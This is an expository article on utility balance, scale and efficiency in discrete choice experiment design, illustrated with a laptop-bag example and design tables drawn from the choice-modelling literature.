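# Utility balance and task complexity in the design of discrete choice experiments

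## Choice experiments and the logit model behind them

A discrete choice experiment is a survey in which people repeatedly choose one option from a small set of described options. The researcher changes the descriptions from question to question and infers from the answers what people value and how much. Bliemer and Rose, in *Designing and Conducting Stated Choice Experiments*, trace the method to early tests of economic theory, such as Thurstone's 1931 work on indifference curves. Market researchers call it choice-based conjoint analysis. The options need not exist yet, so firms and governments can ask about products they have not built or policies they have not adopted.

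Researchers disagree about which options to put side by side in a choice experiment. In theory, two options of nearly equal value can be the most informative pair to ask about, but they can also be the hardest to choose between.

### One choice set

Hauser (2015), in *Note on Conjoint Analysis*, a handout for MIT management students, illustrates the method with two laptop bags that differ in two features and in price. Respondents assume that the bags are alike in every other way. A question of this kind might look as follows, with "neither" as a third possible answer:

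| | Bag A | Bag B |
|---|---|---|
| Handle | yes | no |
| Mesh pocket | yes | no |
| Price | $100 | $75 |

The whole question is a choice set, or choice task, and the two bags are its alternatives. Handle, pocket and price are attributes. Each attribute takes one of several levels, and the price levels here are $75 and $100. "Neither" is an opt-out. Many surveys instead offer "keep things as they are", which researchers call the status quo.

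The bag is a real product. Dahan, Hauser and colleagues (2002), in *Application and Test of Web-based Adaptive Polyhedral Conjoint Analysis*, questioned more than 300 people about it while it was still a prototype, varying nine features and a price of $70 or $100. Their study was not strictly a choice experiment, because respondents rated how strongly they preferred one bag to the other. Afterwards each respondent received $100, picked one of five bags and kept the bag and the change. In most studies the answers are only hypothetical.

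Toubia, Hauser and Simester's *Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis* reproduces a simple choice task from a study for Polaroid, in which people picked one of several instant cameras or "none of these". Bliemer and Rose advise including a "none" option when the researcher wants to predict total demand, since real customers can choose not to buy, and allow leaving it out when only the relative appeal of the products matters. They warn that the same survey can give very different results with and without this option.

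Marketers use choice experiments mainly for product design and pricing. *The Strategic Implications of Scale in Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis* (Hauser, Eggers and Selove, 2019) cites an estimate of 18,000 conjoint studies a year, more than 80% of them choice-based. The figures come partly from Sawtooth Software, which sells conjoint software, so they are best read as an order of magnitude. One study in Hauser's handout offered people twelve sets of four wines to learn what they thought of screw caps. Australians and New Zealanders liked screw caps as much as cork, while Americans rated them well below even synthetic cork. Judges have also awarded damages of a billion dollars or more in patent and copyright cases that relied on choice experiments.

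Environmental economists use choice experiments to put a money value on things that nobody sells. *Design efficiency for non-market valuation with choice modelling* (Scarpa and Rose, 2008) describes the usual format, in which respondents see two hypothetical policies and the status quo, each with its effects and its cost. Transport planners ask people to choose between routes, or between car, train and bus, often to learn how much travellers would pay to save time. In a typical health question, a doctor chooses between radiotherapy, surgery and no treatment for a 70-year-old patient with advanced prostate cancer, given each treatment's chance of a cure and risk of lasting side effects. Louviere and Lancsar, in *Choice experiments in health*, date the rapid growth of the health literature to the mid-1990s and say that few applications had followed best practice by the time they wrote.

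### From answers to part-worths

All these researchers want to estimate the part-worth, the utility that one attribute level contributes to an alternative. Hauser's illustrative part-worths for the bag are 5 units of utility for the price cut from $100 to $75, 2 for the handle and 1 for the mesh pocket. Utility has no natural unit, but the price part-worth can convert it to dollars. If $25 is worth 5 units, each unit is worth $5, so this buyer would pay up to $10 more for a handle and $5 more for a pocket. Willingness to pay for a feature is therefore its part-worth divided by the part-worth of a dollar.

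A buyer with these values should take Bag B, because the handle and pocket are worth $15 together and cost $25. Conversely, a buyer who takes Bag B reveals that the two features are worth less than $25 to them. Hauser describes choice data as a set of inequalities like this one. A choice among four alternatives gives three inequalities, since the buyer preferred the chosen option to each of the others, so sixteen such questions give 48.

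If people answered without error, solving the inequalities would be the whole job. In practice the same person may answer the same question differently on Tuesday, and some inequalities will contradict others. The standard remedy is to add an error term. In the notation of Hess and Train (2017), in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models*, slightly simplified, the utility of alternative j is

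Uⱼ = xⱼβ + εⱼ

where xⱼ lists the attribute levels of the alternative, β lists the part-worths, and εⱼ stands for everything else that bears on the choice. That last term covers the respondent's feelings about the colour in the photograph, a feature nobody thought to list, and plain inattention. The person takes the alternative with the highest U. If the errors are independent draws from one extreme-value distribution, a lopsided bell curve, the probability of choosing alternative i has a simple form:

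Pᵢ = exp(xᵢβ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼβ)

This is the logit model. Each alternative gets a share of the probability in proportion to the exponential of its utility.

We can apply the logit formula to the two bags by treating Hauser's numbers as logit part-worths and leaving out "neither" for now. Bag A has the handle and the pocket but not the low price, so its utility is 2 + 1 = 3. Bag B has only the low price, so its utility is 5. The exponentials are about 20.1 and 148.4, so the probability that the buyer chooses Bag B is 148.4 / (20.1 + 148.4), or about 88%. Adding 10 units to both utilities would not change this probability, because it depends only on the difference between them.

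Suppose the maker cuts the price of Bag A to $90. At $5 per unit of utility, the cut adds 2 to Bag A's utility, so both bags now have a utility of 5 and each has a 50% chance of being chosen. Utility balance is the closeness of the alternatives in expected utility, and so in choice probability. The price cut turns a fairly unbalanced pair into a perfectly balanced one.

The same formula can include an opt-out, which has no attributes, so its utility is a single constant. If that constant is 4, the predicted shares in the original question are 9% for Bag A, 67% for Bag B and 24% for neither. The logit formula makes "neither" take customers from both bags in proportion to their original shares, but people don't always choose this way. Bliemer and Rose report one study in which some alternatives lost disproportionately many customers once respondents could decline, and two in which the researchers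 found no such pattern.

### Scale

So far the error has had a fixed size. To let it vary, Scarpa and Rose write the formula with one more number, the scale λ, which multiplies all the utilities:

Pᵢ = exp(λxᵢβ) / Σⱼ exp(λxⱼβ)

The scale parameter λ is inversely related to noise. TFResource's *The Multinomial Logit Model*, a reference chapter for transport modellers, gives the variance of the error as π²/(6λ²), so halving the scale quadruples the variance. Bierlaire's *Derivation of the logit model* shows that as λ approaches zero, noise dominates and every alternative becomes equally likely to be chosen. As λ grows without limit, the person always chooses the best alternative, even if it is only slightly better than the others.

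λ and β appear only multiplied together, so an analyst can estimate only their product, λβ. A buyer who cares a great deal about handles and prices but answers carelessly has the same choice probabilities in every possible question as one who cares half as much and makes errors half as large. An analyst cannot distinguish the two buyers with any amount of choice data. The usual practice is to set λ to 1 and report the product as though it were β. Bierlaire points out that λ still exists even though nobody can estimate it.

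For the laptop bag, the consequences of a change in scale look like this. The true part-worths are Hauser's in every row.

| Scale λ | Error variance | Chance of choosing Bag B | Estimated part-worth, handle | Estimated part-worth, $25 price cut | Willingness to pay for handle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.6 | 73% | 1 | 2.5 | $10 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 88% | 2 | 5 | $10 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 98% | 4 | 10 | $10 |

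Noisier answers look the same as weaker preferences. An analyst who saw only the first and third rows might conclude that the first group hardly cares about handles, when it cares as much as the other group but answers less consistently. Louviere (2001) argued in *What If Consumer Experiments Impact Variances as Well as Means?* that this confusion undermines published findings in many areas of consumer research, where reported differences in preference may be differences in variability.

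The last column shows why many practitioners do not worry about it. Willingness to pay is a ratio of two part-worths, and λ cancels because it multiplies both. Carson, Louviere and Wasi (2009) also note in a footnote to *A Cautionary Note on Designing Discrete Choice Experiments* that a wrong error variance scales all parameters up or down in proportion and leaves willingness to pay unbiased.

Forecasts, however, depend on scale. In the table above, Bag B's market share moves from 73% to 98% with no change in anyone's tastes. Hauser and colleagues studied the consequences for smartwatches. When scale is high, customers respond sharply to small price differences, so firms compete harder and prices fall. Across the range of scales they took as typical, the equilibrium price for two competing firms varied by $158, or more than $1.8 billion in revenue on 2016 Apple Watch sales. Scale also changed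 which product the second firm to enter should sell against its rival's silver watch: a gold one at a scale of 0.8, and a silver one at 0.4. Yet the estimate of scale is sensitive to survey details that look harmless. In these experiments, relative scale ranged from 0.35 to 1.00 depending on whether respondents saw realistic images or text and whether their answers had real consequences for them.

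λ cancels only if it is the same for every question in the survey. Suppose a survey has two questions, each asking people to choose between a bag with a handle and a cheaper bag without one. In the easy question the handle costs $25 extra, the plain bag is ahead by 3 units of utility, and 95% of people take it. In the hard question the handle costs $12.50 extra and the plain bag is ahead by only half a unit, so 62% would take it at the same scale. But people find this question difficult and answer it at half the scale, so only 56% take the plain bag. An analyst who assumes one scale for both questions has to explain the 56% with part-worths alone, and would estimate that the handle is worth $11.36 when its true worth is $10. The estimate rises as the gap in scale widens, reaching $12.50 if people answer the hard question at random.

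There is good reason to doubt that λ is constant. *Dissecting the random component of utility*, a review of the empirical work, concluded that error variances are unlikely to be constant between people, within one person, or across times and places. This variation is hard to measure. The model in *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* includes a term for people whose choices are more random than other people's. Hess and Train show that this term cannot separate such differences from differences in taste, although many researchers have used it for that purpose. A person whose part-worths are all large may be unusually consistent or may care more about every attribute, and the estimated term reflects both. Comparing versions of a survey is easier if the researcher assigns people to them at random. Tastes should then be the same on average in each group, so if all part-worths shrink together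 in one version, noisier choices are the natural explanation.

### The dispute over efficient designs

A researcher can ask only a few of the possible questions. Nine two-level features and two prices make 1,024 different laptop bags and more than half a million possible pairs, of which one respondent might see sixteen. The list of choice sets the researcher chooses is the experimental design, and some designs yield much more precise estimates than others. As Toubia and colleagues point out, the precision depends on the choice probabilities, which depend on the part-worths the researcher is trying to estimate. Designers therefore assume values for the part-worths in advance, which they call a prior. Scarpa and Rose defend this practice, arguing that a researcher can nearly always predict at least the sign of the price coefficient, and often much more. A computer can then use the prior to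 calculate the Fisher information of any candidate design, which measures how precisely the answers can be expected to estimate the parameters. It can also search for a design with a low D-error, a single number that summarises the remaining imprecision.

The dispute is about the λ in that calculation. A designer who ranks candidate designs this way assumes that the scale, λ, is constant, as if people would answer every survey equally well. The ranking measures statistical efficiency, the precision a design would give if respondents behaved exactly as the model assumes. Critics object that the design itself changes the scale. A design may score well because it asks harder questions, which people answer less consistently, so λ falls and the estimates are less precise than predicted. The part of precision that depends on how carefully and consistently people answer is called response efficiency,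 and a D-error computed at a constant scale does not reflect its loss. *Designing Discrete Choice Experiments* (Louviere, Islam and colleagues, 2008) reports 44 experiments on two product categories, which varied the number of attributes and the differences between their levels. Answers became less consistent as statistical efficiency rose. This result supports the critics, but which design is better depends on the size of the effect. If scale falls only a little, the efficient design still gives better estimates than an easy one. If it falls a lot, the easier survey gives better estimates despite its worse D-error. If it falls for some questions and not others, the willingness-to-pay estimates will also be wrong.

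## Why near-equal alternatives are informative and exact ties need not be

Huber and Zwerina (1996), in *The Importance of Utility Balance in Efficient Choice Designs*, made the best-known argument in marketing for hard questions. They argued that a reasonable prior makes a design more efficient because it lets the researcher group alternatives with similar choice probabilities in the same question. The argument rests on the Fisher information in a single answer, which also shows where the argument no longer holds.

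### The information in one answer

For a question with two alternatives, let d be the first alternative's attributes minus the second's, so that v = dβ is the difference in utility. With the scale set to 1, the probability of choosing the first alternative is p = 1 / (1 + exp(−v)).

Suppose the researcher knows every part-worth except the handle's. How well an answer pins it down depends partly on how far p moves when the part-worth changes a little, and that slope is p(1−p)d. It also depends on the noise, because a choice that comes up with probability p has a variance of p(1−p). The Fisher information is the square of the slope divided by the variance:

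[p(1−p)d]² / [p(1−p)] = p(1−p)d²

A question is most informative when p is 0.5, even though answers are most erratic there, because p also responds most strongly to the part-worth at that point and the slope enters the formula squared. The factor p(1−p) is 0.25 at p = 0.5, 0.21 at 0.7, 0.09 at 0.9 and 0.01 at 0.99. Information adds up over independent answers, and the standard error of the estimate is roughly one over the square root of the total. If one bag has a handle and the other does not, reaching a standard error of 0.1 takes 400 answers to a 50/50 question and about 1,100 to a 90/10 question.

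With several unknown part-worths, the information becomes a matrix, p(1−p)dd′, where dd′ is the table of products of each entry in d with itself and every other entry. Two identical bags have p = 0.5, which maximizes p(1−p), but every entry in d is zero, so the whole matrix is zero. People will split evenly between the bags, and the researcher will learn nothing about the part-worths.

Most real cases lie between these extremes, including the laptop bags from the previous section. In the original question, 88% of people take Bag B, so the first factor is 0.105. Cutting Bag A's price to $90 produces an exact tie and raises the factor to 0.25, so the question yields more than twice as much information about the handle. But the cut also shrinks the price difference from $25 to $15, which is 0.6 of its original size. The information about price therefore falls from 0.105 to 0.25 × 0.6² = 0.09.

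### Several alternatives, and whole surveys

Rose and Scarpa (2007), in *Designs efficiency for non-market valuation with choice modelling*, an earlier working paper by the two economists, give the formula for any number of alternatives. First average the attribute lists of all the alternatives in the choice set, weighting each by its choice probability, and call the result x̄. The information in one answer is then

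I = Σⱼ Pⱼ (xⱼ − x̄)(xⱼ − x̄)′

With two alternatives this reduces to p(1−p)dd′. Huber and Zwerina's abstract refers to the same operation as probability centring and weighting.

For a single attribute, the formula is the variance of its level across the alternatives, weighted by how likely people are to choose each one. An attribute is therefore very informative when its levels differ widely among options that people might realistically pick. If the researcher adds "neither" to the original pair of bags, Bag A's share falls to 9%. Only Bag A has a handle, so the information about the handle falls from 0.105 to 0.09 × 0.91, or about 0.08.

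Adding these matrices over all choice sets and respondents gives the information in the whole survey, and the inverse of the total approximates the covariance matrix of the estimates. The D-error is the determinant of that inverse raised to the power 1/K, where K is the number of parameters. The A-error is the trace of the same inverse, which is the sum of the variances.

### Why a survey of exact ties fails

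A survey with perfect utility balance in every question would be unusable, even if the alternatives differed a great deal. In an exact tie, the attribute differences d satisfy dβ = 0. If this holds in every question, the information matrix multiplied by β is also zero, so for nonzero β the matrix has no inverse and the D-error is infinite.

Exact ties need not be informative because doubling all the part-worths would preserve every tie. Answers to tied choices therefore could not distinguish people who care a lot about the attributes from people who hardly care.

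Toner, Grant-Muller and colleagues (1998) give a transport example in *Anything You Can Do, We Can Do Better*. A traveller who values time at 1.5 pence a minute is indifferent between two options if one is ten minutes faster and costs 15 pence more. If every question in a survey offers time at that price, such as 20 minutes for 30 pence or 40 minutes for 60 pence, the researcher cannot estimate the model. If half the travellers choose the faster option, the researcher can conclude that 1.5 pence is about right. If 60% choose it, the value must be higher, but how much higher depends on the scale, which the researcher cannot estimate from these questions.

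### The best split

The most informative question must therefore be somewhere between a tie and a foregone conclusion. Its exact position follows from a short calculation.

Suppose there are K attributes. The researcher makes the differences in K−1 of them as large as possible and codes these differences as +1 or −1. Each difference is positive as often as negative and no two are correlated, so the design is orthogonal. The last attribute is continuous, such as price, and the researcher sets it in each question to produce the desired utility difference v, which is the favourite's utility minus the other alternative's.

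In each question, v equals the price difference times its part-worth, plus the contributions of the other attributes. The list of v's can therefore replace the list of price differences in the calculation, and the determinant changes only by a constant factor. After this substitution, none of the K columns is correlated with any other. Each of the K−1 fixed attributes contributes p(1−p) per question, and the v column contributes p(1−p)v². The determinant is their product:

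det I ∝ [p(1−p)]ᴷ · v²

The first part favours balance and the second favours a large gap in utility. Taking logarithms, differentiating with respect to v and setting the result to zero gives

v · tanh(v/2) = 2/K

where tanh(v/2) is simply 2p − 1. The equation has no closed solution, but a computer solves it at once:

| Attributes K | Best utility difference v | Best split |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.40 | 92 / 8 |
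| 2 | 1.54 | 82 / 18 |
| 3 | 1.22 | 77 / 23 |
| 4 | 1.04 | 74 / 26 |
| 8 | 0.72 | 67 / 33 |
| 20 | 0.45 | 61 / 39 |

The best split moves towards 50/50 as attributes are added, because a high p(1−p) benefits all K columns, while a large v benefits only one. For large K, the best v is close to 2/√K, so it never reaches zero. It is also best to give every question the same v. With these contrasts, the determinant depends on the v's through their sum and the product of the p(1−p) terms, and for a given sum that product is highest when the v's are equal.

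The peak is fairly flat on one side and steep on the other. With four attributes, a researcher who asks 80/20 questions instead of 74/26 questions needs only 4% more respondents for the same D-error, and one who asks 65/35 questions needs 10% more. The increase is 29% at 60/40, 47% at 90/10 and 77% at 55/45, so in this set-up a nearly perfect tie is a worse question than one that nine people in ten answer the same way.

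Kanninen (2002), in *Optimal Design for Multinomial Choice Experiments*, derived designs of this kind for choices among two or more alternatives. They look like standard designs, except that the researcher adjusts one attribute to control the response probabilities. For two alternatives, Kanninen found that the best split is 82/18 with two attributes, 74/26 with four and 67/33 with eight, in agreement with the equation. The method is practical because the researcher can make this adjustment without knowing any part-worth. If 90% of a pilot sample choose the same bag, for example, the researcher can raise its price until the share falls to the target.

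The laptop bag shows what such a design looks like. Take Hauser's illustrative part-worths, which make the handle worth $10 and the pocket worth $5. There are three attributes including price, so each question should split people 77/23:

| Favourite has | Other bag has | Price of the favourite |
|---|---|---|
| handle and pocket | neither | $8.90 more |
| handle | pocket | $1.10 less |
| pocket | handle | $11.10 less |
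| neither | handle and pocket | $21.10 less |

If the researcher changed these price gaps to $15, $5, $5 and $15, and always made the better-equipped bag the more expensive one, all four questions would be exact ties. If the guesses were right, that survey would confirm the dollar values of a handle and a pocket, but it could not estimate any part-worth.

### When every level can move

Toner and colleagues allowed every attribute to move, and chose all the differences to minimise the variance of one coefficient at a time. Apart from the useless solution in which every question has the same tie, their condition for the best question is

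(1−2P)v + 2 = 0

Since 2P − 1 equals tanh(v/2), this is the equation above with K = 1. It gives v = ±2.399 and choice probabilities of 0.917 and 0.083, whatever the number of attributes. They concluded that choices close to 50/50 are not desirable for efficiency, and credit Gunn with the same conclusion in 1981. Their advice contradicted the common practice of building surveys around marginal choices.

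Kanninen's splits differ from Toner and colleagues' 92/8 because the two analyses let different things vary. If the researcher can stretch every difference in a question by the same factor t, then v is multiplied by t and dd′ by t². The best stretch maximises p(1−p)v², whatever the number of attributes. The differences that Kanninen holds fixed cannot grow, so they can contribute more information only through a larger p(1−p), which pulls the optimum towards balance.

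Toner and colleagues also found that the t statistic, the ratio of an estimated coefficient to its standard error, cannot exceed about 0.66 times the square root of the number of questions. Nine ideal questions therefore give a single respondent a t of at most 1.99, just above the usual threshold for significance. Toner and colleagues had no formal proof, but the limit follows from a general inequality. The squared t for any one coefficient cannot exceed the squared t for the joint test that all the part-worths are zero, which is at most the sum of p(1−p)v² over the questions. Only one coefficient at a time can reach the limit. The 0.917 rule also fails when the utility function includes a constant, as it does with an opt-out, and they left that case unresolved.

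### When levels have limits

Stretching the differences soon runs into practical limits. To turn a 55/45 question into a 92/8 question, a researcher would have to make every difference twelve times larger. But a bag either has a handle or doesn't, and a bag that costs twelve times as much as its rival is implausible. When Toner and colleagues applied their method to a survey of parking choices, they stopped before a further round of optimisation because it would have required implausible values, though it would also have improved precision.

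Their remedy is to restrict the search to reasonable levels, which is easier with many attributes because each has to contribute less of the utility difference. But these limits can make the best split impossible. Suppose the price gap in the bag survey cannot exceed $10. The fourth question in the table needs a gap of $21.10 to make the plain bag the favourite. With the plain bag only $10 cheaper, 73% of people still choose the bag with the handle and the pocket, and the question nearly duplicates the first. If the researcher also reduces the third question's gap to $10, the D-error of the whole design rises by about a quarter. A researcher facing such limits should use the extremes of the fixed attributes and bring the probabilities as near to the target as the price range allows.

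Conversely, if the part-worths are small compared with the noise, even the widest permissible differences may leave choices close to 50/50. In that case, the researcher should make the differences as large as possible rather than seek balance.

### Accurate answers favour closer questions

The best question also depends on how carefully respondents answer. *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis* (Hauser and Toubia, 2005) states as a proposition that, for choices between two alternatives, the most A-efficient question becomes more balanced as people's answers become more accurate. The paper represents greater accuracy by multiplying all the part-worths by a larger number, which has the same effect as a higher scale. If people answer carefully, even a modest advantage for one bag makes nearly all of them choose it, so p(1−p) falls quickly as the utility gap widens,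 whereas if they answer carelessly, the researcher can widen the gap a long way before the choice becomes predictable.

The proof in the paper's Technical Appendix fixes every attribute difference except one and finds the value of the last one that maximises the trace of the information matrix. The proposition concerns the A-error, which is the trace of the inverse of that matrix, so the proof supports the proposition for a simpler criterion. The appendix presents the trace as a way to illustrate the basic intuition.

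A pair of bags shows how much the best price gap depends on the criterion. One bag has a handle worth $10, and the other is plain and cheaper, so they tie when the price gap is $10. The table gives the best gap for the question in which the plain bag is the favourite, first by D-error with K = 2 and then by the appendix's trace, with price measured in steps of $25.

| Scale | Best gap, D-error | Share choosing plain bag | Best gap, trace | Share choosing plain bag |
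|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $25.40 | 82% | $18.00 | 69% |
| 1 | $17.70 | 82% | $11.50 | 58% |
| 2 | $13.90 | 82% | $10.40 | 54% |

By either criterion, the best price gap approaches the $10 tie as people become more consistent. Under the D-error, the best split stays at 82/18 at every scale and only the gap that produces it changes, while under the trace the split moves towards 50/50. The best gap under the trace also depends on the units. At a scale of 1, measuring price in single dollars changes it from $11.50 to $16.80, because the price difference then dominates the sum. A change of units multiplies every design's D-error by the same amount, so it cannot change which design has the lowest D-error.

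Hauser and Toubia also point to earlier simulations that agree with the proposition. When Huber and Zwerina assumed more accurate responses, their procedure accepted more of the changes that increase balance. In practice, however, a designer has to guess the respondents' accuracy in advance. Someone who overestimates it will ask questions whose alternatives are too close in utility, and the penalties above show that this can raise D-error more than asking questions that are too easy.

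### Balance with the differences held fixed

A researcher can bring two options closer in utility by making each better on some attributes and worse on others, or by making the options more alike, but only the first method reliably adds information.

Suppose two bags differ in all three features, with a $25 price gap. If one bag has the low price, the handle and the pocket, it leads by 8 units of utility and practically everyone chooses it. If one bag has the low price and the other has the handle and pocket, the lead is 2 units. The second question carries about 313 times as much information about each part-worth, and the entire gain comes from p(1−p) because the feature differences are equally large in both questions. Huber and Zwerina's argument holds most clearly in this situation.

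Now suppose both bags have the handle and the pocket, and one costs a dollar less. The split is 55/45, much closer to balance than the 88/12 of the original question. But a dollar is only a twenty-fifth of the original price difference, so the information about price falls from 0.105 to 0.0004, and the question gives no information about the features.

A measure of balance alone cannot distinguish these two cases. One such measure, which Rose and Scarpa take from Kessels and colleagues, runs from 0% when every choice set has a completely dominant alternative to 100% when all alternatives are equally likely to be chosen. For two alternatives it equals 4p(1−p), the first factor of the information formula without the second, so two identical bags would score 100%. Rose and Scarpa note that its originators did not propose it as a measure of efficiency, and they use it to screen out questions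 with a dominated option.

The gain from balance also applies only to choices. In surveys that collect ratings, as the study of the prototype laptop bag did, the information in an answer is proportional to dd′ alone under the usual linear model. Hauser and Toubia point out that balancing such questions brings no benefit from p(1−p) and pushes the design towards dβ = 0 for every question, where the estimates break down. For ratings, researchers should therefore prefer large, uncorrelated differences and ignore balance.

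## How utility-balanced designs are computed and what they save

The D-error and the A-error each reduce the covariance matrix of the estimated part-worths to a single number, which a computer can use to compare candidate surveys. Choice Modelling Academy's *Day 1 Session 3 C Efficient designs* (2025), a set of course slides, gives this matrix for a survey with three parameters:

| | β₁ | β₂ | β₃ |
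|---|---|---|---|
| β₁ | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| β₂ | 0.14 | 0.79 | 0.06 |
| β₃ | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.12 |

The diagonal entries are the variances, so the standard errors are their square roots, 0.60, 0.89 and 0.35. The other entries are covariances, which measure how much the errors in two estimates vary together. The determinant of the matrix is 0.0278, and since there are three parameters, the D-error is its cube root, 0.303. The A-error is the average of the diagonal, 1.27/3 = 0.423. The formula in the previous section omits the division by three, which does not change the ranking of designs.

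Unlike the A-error, the determinant takes the covariances into account. It is related to the volume of the region in which the true part-worths plausibly lie. *Construction of Heterogeneous Conjoint Choice Designs* describes the determinant as the main criterion for building efficient choice designs.

The D-error also converts into survey costs. Doubling the number of respondents halves every entry in the covariance matrix, and therefore the D-error. A design with a 30% lower D-error thus needs 30% fewer respondents for the same precision, provided that people answer both surveys equally well. Nearly all the published savings depend on this conversion.

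### Four properties that compete

According to Huber and Zwerina, researchers had traditionally built choice designs as if every part-worth were zero. They described four properties of a good design:

- Orthogonality: attributes vary independently of each other, so a handle comes with a low price as often as with a high one.
- Level balance: every level of an attribute appears equally often.
- Minimal overlap: alternatives in the same choice set share a level as rarely as possible.
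- Utility balance: alternatives in the same choice set have similar expected utilities.

If all the part-worths are zero, every question is perfectly balanced and only the other three properties matter. The following four questions about the laptop bag have all three. No other set of four pairs with these levels has a lower D-error under zero part-worths. The last two columns use Hauser's part-worths of 5 for the $25 price cut, 2 for the handle and 1 for the pocket.

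| Question | The $75 bag has | The $100 bag has | Utility lead of the $75 bag | Share choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | handle and pocket | neither | 8 | 99.97% |
| 2 | handle | pocket | 6 | 99.8% |
| 3 | pocket | handle | 4 | 98% |
| 4 | neither | handle and pocket | 2 | 88% |

Question 1 is not worth asking, because one bag is better in every respect. Question 4 is the most balanced, but a researcher who asked only Question 4 could not separate the effects of the handle, the pocket and the price, because they would always change together. Increasing balance means giving up some orthogonality, and beyond some point the loss outweighs the gain.

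Even without utility balance, a design often can't have all the other properties at once. *New algorithms for generating balanced efficient stated preference designs* notes that an orthogonal design may not exist when attributes have different numbers of levels or when some combinations are impossible, and that the researcher cannot freely choose how many questions it contains. Orthogonality is also easy to lose after the survey because some people don't answer.

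Whether minimal overlap is best depends on what the researcher wants to estimate. In a paper in conference proceedings published by Sawtooth Software (2000), Chrzan and Orme used simulated data to compare several ways of building designs. They found minimal overlap best for estimating the separate effect of each attribute, but some overlap was useful for estimating interactions, such as when a pocket is worth more on a bag with a handle. The pairs above show why. If two bags differ in everything, the researcher never sees what a pocket adds while the handle stays the same.

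Huber and Zwerina computed the D-error at the assumed part-worths, which puts all four properties on one scale, so they could trade the properties off in the search without ranking them.

### The search

Their method starts from a conventional design and changes it in two ways. Relabelling exchanges the names of two levels throughout an attribute. In an illustration by Scarpa and Rose, exchanging levels 1 and 4 turns the column 1, 3, 4, 2, 4, 1, 3, 2 into 4, 3, 1, 2, 1, 4, 3, 2. Relabelling preserves orthogonality and level balance because they do not depend on which level has which name. It does change the choice probabilities, so some labellings give questions with more evenly matched options than others. Swapping exchanges only a few entries, such as the prices of the two bags in one question. It can improve a single bad question but usually makes the design less orthogonal. Sándor and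 Wedel later added cycling, which shifts the levels within one choice set at a time.

In the bag survey, relabelling does not help, because renaming the two prices only produces the same four questions in a different order. Swapping the prices in Question 1 lowers the D-error under Hauser's part-worths from 22.8 to 19.0. The bag with the handle and the pocket now costs $100 and the plain one $75, which makes the question a copy of Question 4. The swap also introduces a correlation between attributes, since the cheaper bag now lacks a handle in three of the four questions.

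Zwerina, Huber and Kuhfeld (1996) proposed a more general search in *A General Method for Constructing Efficient Choice Designs*. It needs a list of candidate alternatives, for instance every possible bag. SAS, which sells statistical software, describes its version, a macro called %ChoicEff, in these steps:

1. Start from a random design or from one that the researcher supplies.
2. Take an alternative in the design and try replacing it with each candidate in turn.
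3. Keep any replacement that improves efficiency, and go on to the next alternative.
4. Repeat until no replacement helps.
5. Start again from other initial designs and keep the best result.

The restarts are necessary because a design that no single replacement can improve may still be worse than a quite different one.

Suppose the search reaches Question 2 of the bag survey, where a bag with a handle costs $75 and a bag with a pocket costs $100. It lowers the price of the pocket bag to $75. Both bags now cost the same, so the answer no longer gives information about price. But the handle bag's utility lead drops from 6 to 1, and the share of people choosing it falls from nearly all to 73%. The D-error falls to 7.0. The table tracks the survey through both changes, with two more columns for a designer whose part-worths turn out to be wrong.

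| Survey | D-error, Hauser's part-worths | D-error, true part-worths half as large | D-error, true part-worths zero | Average share of the favourite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original four questions | 22.8 | 3.44 | 1.00 | 96.5% |
| After the price swap | 19.0 | 3.22 | 1.26 | 93.5% |
| After the replacement | 7.0 | 2.95 | 2.00 | 86.9% |

The 69% saving is unusually large because the original questions are so lopsided. If the designer assumes part-worths twice as large as the true ones, the final survey still beats the original by 14%. If people care about none of the attributes, the final survey needs twice as many respondents as the original.

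A search that considers only the D-error can also produce questions in which one option is clearly better. In Question 3, replacing the $100 bag with a plain bag at $75 lowers the D-error again, to 5.0. People would then choose between two $75 bags that differ only in a pocket. The logit model predicts that 27% will take the bag without the pocket, and the search counts those answers as information, although few buyers would have any reason to choose that bag. Scarpa and Rose point out that a search over whole choice sets can reject such candidates in advance. But this kind of search has trouble keeping the attribute levels balanced, which is easy for methods like relabelling that work on one attribute at a time.

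Zwerina, Huber and Kuhfeld's own example has nine choice sets. They compared the best design under zero part-worths with the best under their assumed part-worths:

| | Best design for zero part-worths | Best design for assumed part-worths |
|---|---|---|
| D-error if the assumed part-worths are true | 0.630 | 0.399 |
| D-error if the part-worths are zero | 0.306 | 0.365 |
| Average highest choice probability in a set | 0.690 | 0.474 |

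The D-error falls by 37%, which they equate with 37% fewer respondents, but the new design would need 19% more respondents if the part-worths were actually zero. The last row shows a drawback that the D-error doesn't measure. The favourite in a typical question gets less than half of the choices under the new design, compared with more than two thirds under the old one, so respondents face closer decisions throughout the survey.

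### What the search saves

Huber and Zwerina applied their procedure to five designs and reported that it reduced the number of respondents needed for a given level of error by 10–50%. These reductions are calculated, and field experiments would have to test whether they hold with real respondents.

Vendors advertise similar gains. In an example from SurveyEngine's *D-efficiency*, an orthogonal design needs 18 choice sets and an efficient one reaches the same D-error with 12. With 200 respondents, the efficient design needs 2,400 answers instead of 3,600. SurveyEngine adds that if each person answers only six questions, the efficient design needs a 50% smaller sample. By its own figures, the reduction is a third, from 600 respondents to 400.

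Scarpa and Rose made a broader comparison. They built fifteen designs for the same imaginary study, in which people choose between two policies and the status quo. The policies have three attributes with part-worths of 1, 2 and 3 and a price with a part-worth of −1, and the status quo has a constant of 1. Each design has 20 choice sets. To compare them, Scarpa and Rose calculated how many times people would have to complete the whole design before every coefficient became statistically significant. For a coefficient β with standard error s.e. from one completion, the number is

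n = (1.96 × s.e. / β)²

For example, with β = 1.2 and a standard error of 2, n is 10.7, so the researcher needs 11 completions. The coefficient that needs the most completions sets the sample size. In the table, each completion counts as 20 choices, and balance is the measure that runs from 0% to 100%.

| Design | Balance | Choices needed |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal, picked at random | 5% | 3,220 |
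| Orthogonal, lowest D-error | 5% | 200 |
| One policy always better on every attribute but dearer | 3% | 280 |
| Highest balance | 41% | 220 |
| Lowest D-error | 10% | 140 |
| Lowest A-error | 10% | 100 |
| Smallest required sample | 24% | 60 |

The two orthogonal designs differ by a factor of 16, although both satisfy the textbook requirement. Researchers typically generate one orthogonal design and use it, but Scarpa and Rose recommend that anyone who wants orthogonality at least generate several and choose among them.

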